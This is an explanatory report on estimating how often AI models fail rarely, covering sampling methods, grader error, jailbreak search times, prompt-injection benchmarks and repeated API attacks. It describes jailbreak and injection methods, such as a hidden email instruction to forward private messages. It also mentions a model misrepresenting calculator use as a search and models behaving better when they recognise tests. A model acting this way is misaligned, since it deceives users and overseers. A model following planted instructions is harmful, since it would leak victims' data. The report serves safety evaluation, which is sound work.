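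OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median predicted rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of their largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test system and the live one, and without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor, but it did better on most of the categories whose rates changed substantially.

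Even with this much data, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be noticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. To be almost sure of ten appearances, they needed an expected count of about 20, or a rate of 1 in 35,000.

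Published rates near zero need careful reading because the researchers add half a failure to each count before comparing rates. No failures in 30,000 requests therefore becomes a rate of 1 in 60,000. This is a reasonable best guess, but the 95% upper bound from the same data is six times higher, at 1 in 10,000.

The study also shows why a score on difficult prompts can't replace a natural failure rate. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21% of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, but in only 63 of every 100,000 replies in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, it failed on none of the difficult prompts but about 11 times per 100,000 replies in production. Models also often recognise artificial tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations.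 If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

A baseline therefore applies only to the traffic, model version, settings, safeguards, and grader used to measure it. The ChatGPT figures exclude API and business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Someone estimating the failure rate for API customers would need a different sample.

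### Making failures common and correcting for it

Direct sampling wastes nearly all its effort on requests that cause no failure. *Importance sampling* draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are more common and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the probability of drawing sample x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability under the substitute, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all samples that fail,

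where *N* is the total number of samples. Suppose failures have a true probability of one in a million, and the substitute makes every failure 100,000 times more likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples will fail. Each counts for only 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

This estimator is right on average as long as the substitute can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If half the failure probability comes from a kind of failure that the substitute almost never produces, most runs will give about half the true rate. Occasionally a run will include one of these failures, and its weight will be so large that the estimate is far too high.

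*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the general problem for language models. Wu and Hilton used very small models with one, two or four layers. A "failure" was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as pieces of Python code or Spanish text. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

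One importance sampler used gradients to find which input tokens made the target output more likely, and drew those tokens more often. It treats each token separately, so it can miss failures that need a particular combination of tokens. A second sampler changed whole inputs one token at a time, using a random walk that favoured inputs closer to producing the target output. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

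Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't require finding a single failing input. In its main version, the evaluator records the model's internal state just before the output for *n* ordinary inputs, and splits each state into two parts, *a* and *b*, that are uncorrelated across the sample. The evaluator then combines every *a* with every *b*. The estimate is

(number of combinations that would produce the target) / *n*².

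In this way, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial states. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. Importance sampling was more accurate in the experiments, though both approaches beat the best constant guess. Activation extrapolation is still of interest where searching for an input is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of a secure hash function, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

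These results overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known answers before scoring them. An evaluator with a real model doesn't have those answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise this step in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also report that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest targets and gives an estimate of zero, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events. Their own method had less bias, but activation extrapolation could still score better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. For a safety decision, an overestimate may be the better mistake, since an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a model that does fail.

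### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Wu and Hilton varied the input and kept the model's output deterministic. In a chatbot that samples its words, a failure can also be a rare reply to a fixed request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of such replies. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from this altered version, and have a grader identify the harmful ones. They weight each harmful reply x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability that the original model would write that reply and Q(x) is the probability that the less safe version would. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mix the two versions' word probabilities and can switch back to the original model partway through a reply.

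The researchers tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence supports the estimates only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. That is the smallest nonzero rate a direct sample of 10,000 can produce, and the comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero. The paper nevertheless lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion for individual questions. These could be right, but the experiments can't confirm them.

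All the test requests were harmful, so these probabilities apply only to harmful requests. To get the natural failure rate, an evaluator has to multiply them by the fraction of ordinary requests that are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests is harmful and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of those, harmful requests contribute one failure in 10 million requests. The method requires the model's weights, but a developer who has them can use it to estimate the failure rate for people who only have a chat window.

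Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer outputs. They created the substitute model by changing the original model's weights, and limited the changes when a few samples started to dominate the estimate. They studied more than 300 events, with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, an estimate from 128 samples was within a factor of about 16 of the reference value in 95% of runs, averaged over events. Many of the events were simple enough to verify easily, such as whether certain tokens appeared. The experiments don't show that the method is equally accurate for harmful advice or for a much larger model.

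### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Evaluators outside the developer usually have no access to the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method that needs only prompts and replies. The method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones, and it requires a numerical score that rises as the model gets closer to failure. In the main tests, the score was the length of the reply, and failure meant producing at least 20,000 tokens.

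Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. The researchers kept the prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, accepting only changes that left the reply above 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 samples. The longest tenth of this group had at least 1,719 tokens. They repeated the procedure with that threshold and then with 8,118 tokens, after which 33.5% of the samples reached 20,000. The estimate multiplies the shares:

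0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000.

This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced one or two failures.

The researchers tested ten open models and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They also measured repetitive output from the open models. They compared their method with direct sampling in four configurations, and in all four the average of five runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. The smallest estimate for a commercial model was about 1 in 4,300, so these results are not yet evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

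The prompts in this study are also very different from those in ordinary use. The method turns random numbers into 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the resulting prompts. Changing the second model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The researchers describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The method would also be hard to apply to refusals, because there is no obvious way to score how close a model that refused came to answering.

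With access to the model's internals, an evaluator can do something similar while the model is writing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of replies at intervals, copy those that seem more likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. They adjust each reply's weight so that the total probability stays the same. Every word still comes from the original model, and the estimate is right on average whichever replies they copy. They can also reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes, whereas a substitute model designed for the old definition might miss the new failures.

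### Extrapolating from the worst requests

The methods so far try to observe the failure, or something close to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. They measure the probability that each request will make the model produce the failure, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

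If Q(*n*) is the failure probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, they assume that, for large *n*,

−log Q(*n*) = C × *n*⁻ᵏ,

and use the ten highest probabilities in the test to find C and *k*. Suppose that one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The next values are 2.67 and 1.78. The worst request in 10,000 should therefore fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The chance of at least one failure in a deployment then comes from combining the probabilities of all its requests.

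The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Another model wrote the requests, which asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computing power, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a few must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

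In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword indicating useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Deployments with billions of requests are still far larger than any they could check. Extrapolation also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests.

| Study | What varies | Needs the weights? | Range of the checks |
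|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Real conversations | No | Rates down to about 1 in 200,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Random strings of tokens | Yes | Probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to one in a billion, in tiny models |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to a fixed request | Yes | Probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to a fixed request | Yes | Probabilities down to one in a billion, in small models |
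| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | No | Four comparisons with direct sampling |
| Jones and colleagues | Requests written by a model | No, but most tests used output probabilities | Worst request among up to 90,000 |

### When the traffic changes

A natural failure rate can rise without any change to the model. Suppose one type of request makes up 0.1% of traffic and fails 1% of the time. Those requests add one failure per 100,000 total requests. If a new feature makes them ten times as common, they will add about ten.

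Measured failure rates do change this much in practice. For the typical category in their study, Williams and colleagues found more variation over the course of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions, rather than changes in traffic, may explain some of this. Forecasts were also worse with older data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. Developers should therefore date their baselines and measure them again after a major change to the product.

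### When the grader errs more often than the model

Nobody can read millions of replies, so evaluators use another model to identify failures. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable replies, then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies. In a million replies, the grader will flag nine real failures and about 1,000 acceptable replies, so the measured failure rate will be about 100 times too high.

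People can check the flagged replies and remove the false alarms, but that doesn't find the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, finding none in 30,000 replies gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

False alarms distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million failure, each real failure had a weight of 1/100,000, while an ordinary reply had a weight of about 1.1. Wrongly flagging one ordinary reply among the 1,000 samples would make the estimate more than 1,000 times too high. Evaluators should therefore check flagged replies with large weights first.

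Good forecasts don't prove that the grader is right. The ChatGPT researchers used the same graders before and after release, so a mistake that affected both measurements equally would not appear as a forecasting error.

### An attacker who only samples more

The natural failure rate per request, *p*, can limit what attackers achieve only if their requests resemble ordinary traffic. If an attacker is never more than *c* times as likely as an ordinary user to send any given request, the failure rate on the attacker's requests is at most *c* × *p*, because each request's contribution to the total grows by at most a factor of *c*.

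An attacker might send only harmful requests but word them as other people do. If harmful requests make up 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests, *c* is 1,000. If the evaluator knows only that the natural rate is below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate on harmful requests could be as high as 10%. The original sample of 30,000 contained only about 30 harmful requests, too few to rule out a rate that high. If the evaluator could show that the natural rate was below 1 in 10 million, the failure rate on harmful requests would be below 1 in 10,000, and the attacker would need at least 6,900 independent requests for an even chance of success.

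The evaluator can sample harmful requests directly, as Jones and colleagues did, instead of relying on a large multiplier. Their forecasts apply to someone who keeps sending new requests of the same kind, but not to an attacker who learns from the replies and adapts.

The limit becomes useless once an attacker can choose particular inputs, because *c* can then be in the millions, or infinite for an input that ordinary users never send. Choosing these inputs doesn't require a sophisticated method. Kim and colleagues tested a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on many versions of one arithmetic problem, and 82% of its failures involved the same fraction, 2/7. Someone who noticed this could cause errors much more often than average. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful questions without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 paraphrases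 raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

The natural failure rate, *p*, is more dependable as a minimum for the failure rate under attack. An attacker who sends *n* independent ordinary requests will cause at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so if *p* is high, even an attacker who makes little effort is likely to succeed.

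## Estimating failure against people with only a chat window or a planted document

The two weakest attackers an estimator usually has to consider are a person typing into a chat product and a person who plants instructions in material that someone else's AI assistant will read. Researchers call planting such instructions *prompt injection*. A chat user learns something from every refusal, but someone who plants text may never find out whether an assistant read it.

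### Why testers count hours

Most of what an attacker types into a well-defended chatbot fails, but once the attacker finds a method that works, it keeps working. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes this from getting a single toxic reply. Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks systems to test them, and is concerned with harmful projects that would take many exchanges with a model.

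The threshold for a successful jailbreak is high. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. An attacker with such a method will get an answer to nearly every further request, so systems differ mainly in the effort needed to find the method. Measuring that effort in hours allows it to be entered directly into an attacker's budget.

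| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, both attacked on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two categories of request on one model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The 40-fold difference in the first row arose partly because the experts could use a publicly known vulnerability against the older model but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. The ten minutes for the older model is therefore the time it took to find and use someone else's discovery, and nobody knows how long the original discovery took.

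The second row shows why a developer can't use one category's figure for another. Companies have built extra monitoring for a narrow set of biological requests, and other requests may have much weaker protection. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. For those requests, the natural failure rate is already high, and an attacker can raise it only a little.

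More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the improvement in robustness mainly to companies' investment in defences, so an estimator should look at the developer's defences.

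### Later figures

In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier safeguards.

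Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a longer search with a different result. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic's policy allowed. Of the other ten, six produced no working exploit and four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model. Those four don't count as failures if a failure means Fable 5.1 providing a complete exploit, but they might if it means an attacker ending up with one.

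FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also reports large differences between models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and FAR.AI found none below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak, missed by FAR.AI's search, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

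On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of about four-fifths. These results are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find an attack outside the test set.

### How much one search can tell us

Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". Suppose, for example, that a team has the same chance of success in every hour of work. A single success after seven hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average time to success anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours. A search that finds nothing in 74 hours suggests an average of at least 25 hours. An average of 50 hours would fit both results, so those two figures alone couldn't show that one system was harder to break than the other.

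On the same assumption, if a team attacked two equally secure systems once each, luck alone would make the times differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time. The improvement over six months is therefore fairly convincing, while the difference between 30 minutes and 5 hours for two providers is weaker evidence. Experienced teams may be more predictable than this calculation assumes. Repeating the search with several independent teams would show whether these differences are real, but it would be expensive.

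The institute's experts also had more than a chat window. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its biological safeguards to test, along with versions of the model with some protections removed and its internal policy guidance. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off some mitigations and enforcement so they could test parts of the system separately. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a program to send thousands of questions to an unnamed model. An equally skilled person typing into the public product would probably need much longer.

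An estimator can therefore treat these hours as a pessimistic figure for a lone expert with a chat window, but not as a guaranteed minimum, because another expert might start with a better idea or know of an attack the testers didn't.

### One expert team and thousands of amateurs

The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. But a popular chatbot has many novice users, and their combined effort can be large. Suppose 10,000 of them each try for an hour. If a novice's hour is worth a hundredth of an expert's, their combined effort equals 100 expert hours. But if the attack takes a week of building on earlier results, 10,000 separate hours may achieve almost nothing. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from a measurement of seven expert hours.

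Long searches by many people can also fail. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models, withstood over 3,700 hours of human red teaming with one fully successful attack, though the institute's own automated attack later succeeded. Assuming one universal jailbreak every seven hours would have predicted more than 500, which is far too many. The two figures come from different tests, with different people, defences and definitions of success.

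For amateurs, the more important question is often whether somebody else has published a working method. Suppose this happens six times a year and the provider takes five days to block each method. A working method is then public on about 30 days a year, so someone who tries on a random day has about an 8% chance of finding one. Someone willing to wait a few months will probably get one without having to discover it. If the provider blocks each method within a day, the 8% falls to under 2%, even though an expert would still need as many hours to find a new attack. On some models, amateurs may not have to wait. AI Frontiers describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques.

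After a model is released, many more people start looking for ways to break it. According to CybersecAsia, Amazon researchers discovered a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to shut the model down temporarily. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the probability of failure against attackers who are looking for a new one.

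Estimators also need to check whether the jailbreaks people announce online are real and how severe they are. Anthropic examined another public claim about Fable 5 and, as SecurityWeek reports, concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic now rates jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain them. By September it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports none for that model either. This is compatible with the discovery by Amazon's researchers, because a real jailbreak can score below the highest level.

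### Bans and identity checks

Account bans limit how many mistakes an attacker can make. Suppose an expert would trigger the provider's filters 400 times before finding a method that works, and the provider closes an account after ten triggers. The expert then needs 40 accounts. If an account takes only an email address and a subscription, getting 40 is a nuisance. If each one requires a different person's identity document, most amateurs will have to give up, and even a criminal group will have more work.

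Providers can't make the limit as strict as they like, because filters also flag innocent people. If a filter wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, someone who sends 50 messages a day will get about 18 warnings a year. A lifetime limit of ten would lock that person out in less than seven months. The provider could instead allow ten warnings a month, but a patient attacker with one account could stay within that limit by spreading the expert's 400 warnings over 40 months. This kind of ban rule mainly slows attackers down, and identity checks make it harder for them to get around it by opening more accounts.

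A provider can also leave a suspicious account open but make the system more cautious with it. OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, and has worked on combining information from several conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker may therefore face a stronger defence on the hundredth attempt than on the first. If testers use accounts exempt from these measures, they will underestimate the effort an outsider needs to find an attack.

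Bans do much less once an attacker has found a working jailbreak. If it doesn't trigger the filters, it will produce no warnings, so one account may be enough to use it. The attacker may also have developed it on another provider's model, where the target's provider couldn't see the failed attempts. An estimator should therefore apply the account limit to the search on the target system and separately estimate how likely the provider is to notice a working jailbreak.

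Identity checks can also determine which version of a system someone gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. A failure probability measured on the public version doesn't apply to a dishonest employee of an approved organisation or someone who has stolen an employee's login.

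### Text planted for someone else's assistant

Someone who only plants text has no account the provider can close or identity it can check. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward private messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and if one of them asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, the assistant may follow the instruction as though it came from that person.

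The expected number of victims is

people reached × share whose assistant reads the text × share of those assistants that follow it × share of resulting actions that nothing else stops.

Prompt-injection tests mostly measure the third factor. Their designers ensure that the assistant reads the planted text and often give it the tools to do what the attacker wants. In practice, many recipients have no assistant, and many assistants can't send messages or make payments. If an attacker emails 1,000 people and 100 have an assistant that reads the email and can forward messages, a 1% success rate means one victim on average, provided nothing blocks the action.

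### Success after one attempt and after many

The best comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, which runs public competitions where people try to attack leading models with injections. It has worked with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The version in the Fable 5.1 system card has 37 scenarios that involve coding, using software tools or operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models.

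| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |

Among the other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. The figures for Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, come from an earlier set of attacks, so the improvement since then may be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Those figures also show that attempts aren't independent, because a 4.7% success rate on each independent attempt would have grown to about 99% after 100 attempts.

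These numbers depend heavily on the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for Opus 5, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting. Anthropic also began including cases in which a filter passes the request to an older model, although it found that this didn't make models less robust on this benchmark. A developer that compared Fable 5.1's new score with Opus 5's old one would have underestimated the progress.

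An average over many settings can also hide a higher failure rate in the setting that matters. Fable 5.1's 1.0% average combines 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The gap between settings was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

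Developers' own reports are hard to combine. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, which link the model to outside services, while Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test. Google splits its safety information between a model card and a separate report. Even on Gray Swan's shared benchmark, the Claude models ran without their special protections against injection, while other companies' public services may or may not have had such protections on.

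### How much the simulated attacker knows

The benchmark gives the attacker no chance to adapt to the model being tested. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, because the attacks are often tailored to the models that were. This makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting rates are for transfer attacks. An attacker who could practise on the target should succeed more often.

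Anthropic's other tests give the attacker more help. Some use Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from experience which attacks succeed. The table shows Fable 5.1's results in scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. The added safeguards include *probes* that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a filter that can block dangerous actions.

| Test | How the attacker prepared | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken without added safeguards | With them |
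|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | Trained on the same scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Trained for longer on the same scenarios, with more varied attacks | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | Optimised on the same scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

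The coding tests show how misleading a weak attacker can be. On the same 40 scenarios, with the same number of attempts, the first Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. The choice of attacker also changed which model looked more robust. The first attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 (9.26%) as against Opus 5, but the stronger one succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (56.87%).

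Almost all of Fable 5.1's failures in coding came from an interaction between safeguards. When its cybersecurity filter blocks a request, the system can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from the older model's replies, and none came from the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was intended to prevent help with cyberattacks, but it made injections more likely to work. A test of Fable 5.1 without its filters would have missed this.

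The browser test's zero successes in 110 scenarios are limited evidence of safety. The attacks came from work on an older model, so the result mainly shows that those attacks don't transfer to the protected product. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%. The same caution applies to Opus 5's earlier result of zero in 129 browser scenarios.

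Anthropic describes its Shade tests as deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the assistant, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Attackers also get little feedback. If an attacker plants an instruction to send them a file and no file arrives, they can't tell whether the assistant ignored the instruction, a filter stopped it, or no assistant read the page.

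An attacker who can only plant a document can often buy the same product the victim uses and practise on their own documents. This gives them a chat user's feedback while they develop the attack, which they can then carry out with planted text alone. Practice won't reveal the victim's private instructions or the exact tools connected to their assistant, but it may reveal enough for the attack to work. Bans and identity checks can make practice harder, though they don't affect the planted text itself.

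An estimator should therefore calculate the risk from unpractised and practised attackers separately. In the earlier example, 100 assistants read the email and can act on it. Someone who copies an old attack might succeed at a rate like Fable 5.1's 0.1% on the public benchmark, which would mean 0.1 victims on average. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes on. If a practised attacker did as well by email, there would be about 13 victims. That rate comes from coding tests in which the attacker had trained on the exact scenarios, so 13 is probably too high. To get a better estimate, a developer could let testers practise on one set of simulated inboxes, then measure their success on inboxes they have never seen.

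## Estimating failure against automated queries through an API

An API account lets an attacker make far more attempts at little cost, without needing more skill. Someone typing into a chat window might manage 50 attempts in an evening, while a short program can make tens of thousands overnight and have another model check the replies. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that a run of up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and got GPT-4o to answer half of 159 harmful requests.

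An API may also have weaker defences than the chat product. Google's Gemini API had an optional safety filter, which the researchers turned off because an attacker would do the same. An estimate of failure against API customers should be based on the least protective settings a customer can choose.

### How 1% becomes 63%, or 2%

A test with one attempt per request doesn't measure how success is spread across requests, which matters far more when an attacker can easily repeat attempts. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts at each will succeed at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of requests. If 2% of requests have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request will succeed on only 2% of them.

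Real requests vary more smoothly than this. A *beta distribution* describes this variation conveniently because it covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, many requests have a chance of success very close to zero. The last column below uses α = 0.3 and β = 29.7, which again gives an average of 1%.

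| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | 2% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | Chances follow the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 83% |

The last column follows a simple rule, which takes only a few lines to derive. A request with a chance θ per attempt remains unbroken after *n* attempts with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The beta distribution gives each θ a weight proportional to

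θᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹.

Multiplying the two gives θᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵝ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, which has the same form as before with β + *n* in place of β. The total weight under a curve of this form is Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Dividing the new total by the old one gives the average:

unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *n*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *n*)].

When *n* is large, Γ(β + *n*)/Γ(α + β + *n*) is close to *n*⁻ᵅ, so

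unbroken share ≈ C × *n*⁻ᵅ, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The share of unbroken requests falls as a power law in the number of attempts. With an exponent of α = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves that share, from 34% after 1,000 attempts to 17% after 10,000.

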